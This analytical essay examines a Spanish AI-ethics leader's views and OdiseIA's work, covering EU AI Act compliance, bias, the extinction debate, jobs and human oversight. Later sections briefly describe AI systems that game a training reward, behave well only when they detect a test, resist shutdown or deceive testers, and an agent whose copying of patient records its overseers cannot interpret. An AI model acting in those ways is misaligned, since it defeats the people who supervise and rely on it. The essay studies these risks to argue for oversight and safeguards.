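The company must first classify the software. Recruitment is a high-risk use under the EU AI Act. The Act makes an exception for narrow procedural tasks, such as converting CVs to a common format, but not for software that profiles people. Ranking candidates on their personal history counts as profiling. Classification can still go wrong in practice, as when SEDIA rejected an employment tool, IA Select, because the application didn't show that it met the decree's definition of high-risk.

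The next step is risk management. The company lists the ways its software could hurt people, including through foreseeable misuse, and decides how to prevent each. For example, the ranking might disadvantage women, or an employer might use it for a kind of job nobody has tested it on. The company has to keep updating this analysis for as long as the product is in use.

The data checks are meant to detect the first of those harms. For example, a company might test software trained on ten years of one employer's hiring decisions. Given 500 men and 500 women with comparable qualifications, the software shortlists 30% of the men (150) but only 18% of the women (90). Deleting the applicants' sex from the data may not help, because the model can still penalise career breaks, which are more common among women. The developers therefore look for the variables behind the gap, retrain the model and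 repeat the test.

They record all this in the technical documentation, along with the software's purpose, design and known limits. The software must also keep logs, so that someone investigating a complaint can reconstruct what happened. Employers receive instructions on what the ranking means and when not to rely on it.

A company can easily provide human oversight in name only. A recruiter may have the power to change any ranking, but if 1,000 people apply and the recruiter reads only the top 20 CVs, the software has in effect rejected the other 980. The company could also show recruiters a random sample of low-ranked applicants. If recruiters often find good candidates in that sample, the ranking isn't working.

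The last step is the conformity assessment, which checks that all the requirements have been met. For recruitment software, the company does this itself, without an outside inspector. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. Employers who use the software also have duties, such as assigning trained people to oversee it and telling applicants that it is in use.

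The Spanish consumer federation CECU (2023) objected to this reliance on self-assessment in its comments on the draft sandbox decree. The objection is reasonable in the CV example, where the company that chose the fairness test also decides whether its software passed. Inspectors can demand the documents later, but by then the software may have ranked thousands of people. An outside assessment before every sale would catch more errors, but it would cost small firms more and require more qualified assessors.

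The Act originally applied these duties to recruitment tools from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would delay them until supporting standards were ready, or until 2 December 2027 at the latest. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the latest date would move from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. AESIA planned to update its guides once the EU had approved the amendments. The proposal is not binding, so companies' deadlines depend on the Act as amended.

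### Are companies ready, and does regulation slow them down?

When MIT Sloan Management Review asked a panel of experts whether organisations were expanding their risk management enough to deal with AI, Salazar said they were not. Although some leading technology companies and highly regulated sectors had made a start, she thought most organisations were still at an early stage and that AI was spreading faster than their ability to manage it. She blamed a lack of widely accepted standards, a shortage of people who understand both AI and risk management, and a tendency to underestimate how complex the risks are.

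Her answer is an expert's impression without figures, but the Spanish sandbox offers some support for it. Of the 29 applications that SEDIA rejected, nine failed at least partly because the documents didn't show that the system was high-risk. These companies were interested enough in the rules to volunteer. Some may have understood the definition and applied anyway in the hope of free advice, but others had probably misjudged their own product. Her point about standards has held up well. AESIA wrote its guides to fill the gap until common European standards arrived, and the Commission cited the lack of standards as a reason for delaying the high-risk duties.

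OdiseIA's GuIA document names uncertainty about regulation as one of the two main obstacles to mass adoption of AI, along with the difficulty of explaining the most powerful algorithms. On this view, a clear law can speed up adoption, because companies hesitate to invest when they don't know what will be legal. This is OdiseIA's answer to the charge that regulation slows innovation, not a personal statement by Salazar. The guide also argues that ethical principles need the backing of law, since a company that ignores a voluntary principle faces no penalty, and that the law should regulate what people do with AI rather than the technology itself.

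The argument works for companies that are waiting for the rules, though less well for those that find the rules clear but expensive to follow. The delay to the high-risk duties postpones that expense but adds to uncertainty. The AI Act has also moved some way from OdiseIA's preference for regulating uses of AI, because it puts duties on providers of general-purpose models regardless of how people use them.

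María González Veracruz, the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, went further at the sandbox's closing event, saying the project had shown that it is possible to innovate while regulating. The sandbox did show that eleven teams could work through the requirements with help from free consultants and expert advisers. Its budget comes to about €390,000 per completed system, although part of that paid for guides that any company can use. The ministry didn't publish what compliance cost the participants or how long it delayed their products, and her claim can't be tested without those figures. An even better test would be to see how a small firm manages with only the guides.

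### OdiseIA's closeness to companies and the state

GuIA shows how closely OdiseIA has worked with technology companies. Google and Microsoft sponsored the guide, which devotes dozens of pages to each company's methods. PwC did the work for free, but it also sells advice on AI, and its own responsible-AI principles were among the 27 initiatives the team studied. The case study came from Telefónica, where Benjamins worked.

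OdiseIA discloses all of these companies' roles in the guide and says it began with the technology firms because they make many of the products that other businesses use or build on. That is a good reason to include them, since a developer who works with Microsoft's software needs to know what Microsoft provides for checking it, but it is a weaker reason to let them sponsor the guide. Readers who want to know whether these tools are the best available need a comparison that the suppliers haven't paid for.

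The seal could create a conflict of interest. If it goes ahead, companies will want help earning it, and both Deloitte and Raight.ai, the compliance company that Salazar and Benjamins lead, could sell that help. It isn't clear from the contract notice whether the seal's designers may later advise applicants. Barring them from doing so for a few years would protect the seal's credibility with few drawbacks.

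CECU criticised the sandbox decree, not OdiseIA, but its criticism is relevant to who gets to advise the state. The federation complained that the government had allowed too little time for comments, although civil-society groups had been asking to take part in such projects. It wanted specialised groups to help set the criteria for data quality, and a study of each system's effect on fundamental rights. It also warned that Spain might test biometric systems that the final AI Act would ban. SEDIA later admitted Herta Security's BioSurveillance system to the sandbox, but the name alone doesn't show that the tests included any of the uses CECU had warned about.

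OdiseIA is also a civil-society organisation, but it represents a different group of people. In February 2022 it had more than 200 individual members, admitted for their professional expertise, and 11 corporate members. It can tell the government what companies will find workable, but it is less well placed to speak for people such as a job applicant whom a program has ranked low. The AI bill of May 2026 would partly meet CECU's position by requiring the authorities responsible for fundamental rights to take part in every sandbox. The ministry's summary of the bill includes no such guarantee for consumer and civil-rights groups.

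## What she says about the dangers of AI

Salazar mostly warns about harms that organisations can check for, such as biased decisions or people trusting machines too much, and OdiseIA advises organisations on the same kind of harm. In her clearest public statement about human extinction, made in September 2026, she presents AI as something people need in order to survive.

### ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023

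OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following spring the argument about AI was front-page news. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In May, scientists and the heads of leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

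Terrasa's *Cómo regular el auge de la IA* (2023) covered the first letter for *El Mundo* just after Italy blocked ChatGPT. It opens with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that creating a superior intelligence could be the last event in human history, but its headline gives the opposite view, that slowing development is not the solution. Terrasa doesn't quote Salazar, and she is not known to have commented publicly on either letter or on ChatGPT in its first months. Benjamins called for "a little Dutch sobriety" about generative AI in the 2023 issue of *Bifurcaciones*, but his article doesn't show what she thought.

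Her absence from the coverage doesn't show that she had no opinion. *Inteligencia artificial en el debate público*, a study of 2,705 articles from six Spanish newspapers between December 2022 and November 2023, found that the media, regulators and companies dominated the discussion. Civil-society groups, which would include OdiseIA, were underrepresented. The newspapers wrote most about risks to humanity and to individuals, and nearly all of Salazar's later statements are about risks to individuals.

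Salazar commented on generative AI in November 2023, when Sales questioned six Spanish specialists for *Desafíos y oportunidades de la IA*, published in Fundación Telefónica's magazine *TELOS*. She said that AI was advancing exponentially and would advance faster still. Her reasons were mostly commercial, citing more research, more investment, and more companies for which not using AI was "not an option", so she was forecasting AI's spread at least as much as its abilities. She expected generative AI to bring a social revolution that people would have to learn to cope with, and wanted them to be able to tell when a machine had produced something.

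Ramón López de Mántaras, who had contributed to *El mito del algoritmo*, was much gloomier in the same article. He was more pessimistic than optimistic for the first time in his life, because he thought generative AI was practically useless to science and couldn't see clearly who was gaining from it. He also saw no sign that it was leading to general intelligence. Salazar's view of the pace of progress has turned out to be more accurate than his.

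She was also less worried about privacy than some of the other panellists. She said that most of the data AI uses is personal, but that European data protection law should be enough if companies obey it. She made an exception for recommendation engines, whose users often don't realise how much they reveal. Nerea Luis, an AI engineer on the same panel, raised the harder question of how developers should ask permission for the data used to train large models. Someone who posted on a forum years ago never had the chance to refuse, so a law based partly on consent doesn't resolve this question as easily as Salazar suggested.

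### Why she wants human oversight

Asked about ethics, Salazar began with human oversight, which she called one of the main challenges. She told Sales that AI can act autonomously and that people always tend to trust it too much. So she wanted technical safeguards and human supervision, especially where a system's actions could affect someone's fundamental rights.

Her diagnosis is sound, and psychologists call the tendency automation bias. But it is also a problem for her remedy, because the human supervisor is prone to it too. Suppose a bank's software decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 50 wrong. If the employee who reviews them trusts the software and overrules only one in ten of the wrong decisions, 45 mistakes remain. Better software may make the employee less careful. If it made only ten mistakes in 1,000, a reviewer who approved every decision without looking would be right 99%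 of the time.

Airports face the same problem with luggage scanners, since real weapons are rare. Their software adds false images of weapons to the scans so managers can tell whether the screeners are still paying attention. A bank could plant known errors among its loan decisions for the same purpose. Salazar's position needs technical measures of this sort, though she named none in the interview.

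Finding supervisors is also difficult. She told MIT Sloan Management Review that companies would want people who understand both AI and risk management, but few do.

### Bias, and women in AI

Salazar gave a fuller account of the dangers in an essay for Innovaspain, written after the EU AI Act became law in August 2024. She named bias as one of the most significant. AI learns from data that contain traces of past injustice, and without proper supervision it can perpetuate that injustice or make it worse. She said this had already happened in hiring, credit and the courts, and that the results included discrimination by sex and race.

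Amazon's experimental recruitment tool is a good example of what she means. The company trained it on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. Reuters reported in 2018 that the tool had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and that Amazon had abandoned it.

Her explanation is harder to apply to the courts. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated about 45% of black people and 23% of white people as higher risk. The developer replied that a given score meant roughly the same probability of reoffending for both groups.

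Both findings can be true. If police records show one group reoffending more often, an imperfect program generally can't produce scores that mean the same thing for each group and also make false alarms equally common in each. Cleaning the data helps if the records are unfair, for instance if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct. Where a difference remains, someone has to decide which kind of fairness matters more. Salazar told Sales that discrimination could follow when nobody had cleaned and reviewed the data properly. Her explanation fits Amazon's failure better than it fits the dispute over COMPAS.

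She has emphasized what AI does to women more than how few women build it. Her commitment to the second issue shows mainly in the organizations she has joined and led. She belongs to UNESCO's Women4Ethical AI, and four of the seven people named on OdiseIA's board at its launch were women. Baena interviewed her in December 2026 for Efeminista, the equality news site of the agency EFE, though the headline was about machines and affection.

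The two issues only partly overlap. An Amazon team with more women might have noticed sooner that the tool was penalising a word, but most of the CVs would still have come from men.

### "At least for now"

She was most direct about the danger in the Innovaspain essay, where she said it comes from how humans use AI and not, "at least for now", from AI itself. She compared AI with the car and the internet, which also needed regulation to prevent harm. She wanted rules that adapt as the technology changes, because too much regulation could stifle innovation and too little would leave people unprotected. She also worried that, without a clear law, it can be difficult to establish who is liable for an accident that an AI system causes.

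The comparison with cars works well for bias and accidents. Governments made roads safer over decades by studying crashes and requiring seat belts, better brakes and driving tests. They could do so because society survived each crash and could learn from it. People who worry about extinction fear a first accident that nobody could correct, and adaptive regulation is poor protection against that.

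Salazar leaves room for this worry by saying "at least for now", which allows that AI itself might become the danger. She and Benjamins had used the same words about human responsibility in 2021. However, she doesn't say what evidence would convince her that AI had become dangerous. It could be a system that resists being switched off, for example, or one that deceives the people testing it. Unless she specifies some evidence, she could keep repeating the phrase however much AI changes.

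### The extinction debate of September 2026

By September 2026, people inside the industry were warning about AI. Radiocable's *Claves y recomendaciones para sobrevivir en el debate apocalíptico sobre la IA* (2026) refers to warnings from Anthropic and three other large AI companies, and reports that company leaders said the risk was real and asked for a pause in development.

*Diario de León* published Casado's interview with Salazar on 20 September under the headline "La humanidad desaparecerá, pero si no aprovecha la IA" ("Humanity will disappear, but only if it doesn't make use of AI"). The newspaper printed the headline without quotation marks, so an editor may have made her wording stronger. According to the summary, she thinks the world cannot face global problems such as climate change or health crises without the best technologies.

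The reasoning is probably that climate change and epidemics can kill enormous numbers of people, governments need the best available tools against them, and AI is now one of those tools, so giving it up would be dangerous too. Salazar had held part of this view for years, as the chapter on AI's benefits in *El mito del algoritmo* shows.

She is right that stopping does harm, since a new drug that arrives five years late can't help the patients who die in the meantime. But the headline is a stronger claim than the summary, because a climate or health crisis could kill millions of people without causing human extinction.

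The argument also doesn't work against many of the people who fear losing control of AI. Most of them are happy to use AI to find drugs and forecast storms. They want developers to wait before building more capable general systems, not to give up AI.

On the same day, Alicia Ortiz de Zárate, a researcher at the Autonomous University of Madrid, explained that the extinction debate was about agentic AI, meaning systems that act with more autonomy and less human supervision than the chatbots people were used to (Mayo, 2026, *La inteligencia artificial "se nos va de las manos"*). It isn't clear from her explanation how likely she thinks extinction is, but the distinction shows why Salazar's examples may miss the point. A program that predicts how a protein folds doesn't plan or act in the world, so a government could pay for such programs while holding back autonomous agents.

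Salazar could reply that this line is becoming hard to draw. General models now do scientific work, so slowing them would slow some of the research she wants. She could add that a pause by careful companies would let careless ones catch up. Both replies are serious, and they make the disagreement about how much research a pause would slow and how far careless companies would catch up.

Suppose, for illustration, that a one-year pause delayed medical advances that would save a million lives a year. With about eight billion people alive, the pause would on average save more lives than would be lost through the delay if it cut the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000, or 0.0125 percentage points. Someone who thinks a pause would cut the risk by a full percentage point will find the case for it overwhelming, while someone who thinks other countries would carry on may see no benefit.

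Neither the headline nor the summary of Salazar's interview contains a probability, though interviewers rarely ask for one. Her September statement could mean that she considers the risk of losing control negligible, or that she considers it real but smaller than the risk of going without AI.

### Choosing values and making AI follow them

Two weeks after the interview, OdiseIA launched its OdiseIA4Human movement under the slogan of moving from alarm to action. OdiseIA (2026) asks for "less paralysing fear" and more shared responsibility in the press release. Salazar's own words in it are milder than the September headline. She said people had "rightly" been talking about AI's risks for years, but now they had to agree as a society on the future they wanted and work to make AI an ally.

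Even if people first agreed on their values, as OdiseIA wants, an AI system could still fail to follow them. For example, everyone in a city might want its housing office to help the families in greatest need first. But if the office bought an AI system whose developers had rewarded it during training for closing cases quickly, rather than for putting those families first, the system could learn to pick easy cases. The families in greatest need would then wait longer than before.

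This mistake is fairly easy to find because it would show up in the waiting times. A worse case is a system that has learned to behave well when it detects a test and differently in ordinary use. OdiseIA recognises that agreement is not enough, since it also calls for supervision and for human values "from the design itself". It doesn't explain how engineers should build those values in, which researchers have found hardest.

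OdiseIA's claim that people must align with each other before they can move towards a true alliance with AI is also doubtful, because much technical work needs no new agreement. Hardly anyone wants an AI system that lies to its user or ignores an instruction to stop, and developers can work on both problems while citizens still disagree about euthanasia or taxes.

The release opens by stating that using AI is no longer optional, much as Salazar had said in 2023 and again in her essay for Innovaspain. That is true of society as a whole, which can't return to a world without AI, but not of each use, because a school or a court can still turn a system down. Her advice to delegate carefully depends on people having that choice.

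### Jobs

OdiseIA4Human is also the best recent evidence of Salazar's views on work. OdiseIA asks how far people can go by learning to collaborate with AI, and its planned report on jobs from 2027 to 2030 will also look ahead to 2035. The competition to invent new professions will absorb the GenIA awards, which the consultancy Deloitte runs with the university chair that Salazar directs. Entrants must imagine work that combines human abilities with AI, so the format is based on the assumption that the two will go together.

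Working with AI can help each worker and still reduce the number of workers. An agency's ten translators might each produce 2,500 words a day, or 25,000 in total. If they correct AI drafts instead, each can finish 7,500, so the agency needs only four people for the same amount of work. Unless lower prices triple its orders, it no longer has enough work for all ten, and up to six have to find other jobs. Those who stay may well enjoy the work more.

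New professions would help these six only if they could enter them, and a 55-year-old translator may not want to retrain for a job a student imagined. The competition is a reasonable way to get young people thinking about AI, but it can't show how many jobs there will be. The planned report will be more useful if it counts lost jobs as carefully as new ones.

### Can people still supervise AI?

Salazar asked for human supervision of AI in 2023 and 2024, and OdiseIA included it in its programme in October 2026. She originally asked for it because she thought people trust machines too much. Agentic AI adds a second difficulty, because even a sceptical supervisor may not be able to tell what a system's goal is.

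A person reviewing a loan decision can compare it with the applicant's file, but an agent of the kind Ortiz de Zárate described takes many steps by itself, and the supervisor has to work out what they are for.

A record of those steps may not be enough. For example, an AI agent that maintains a hospital's computers might copy a folder of patient records to another server. It may be making a backup or preparing to send the records outside the hospital. The log looks the same either way, so a supervisor who reads every line can't tell which it is.

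Salazar's case for oversight is stronger for some systems than for others. A bank can examine a year's loan decisions, compare the groups of applicants and find out where its software went wrong. Her warning about excessive trust applies there, and more alert supervisors would help. A supervisor of an autonomous agent may lack the evidence to find its errors, however sceptical they are.

The hospital can still limit the damage. It can give the agent access only to the files a task requires, and make it wait for a person's approval before it deletes records or sends them anywhere. These limits fit her call for technical safeguards alongside supervision. They work even when nobody can follow the agent's reasoning, but they also make the agent slower and less useful. The assistant in the synopsis of *Ya están aquí* is attractive because it finishes its work before the user wakes up, which it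 couldn't do if it had to wait for the user's permission.
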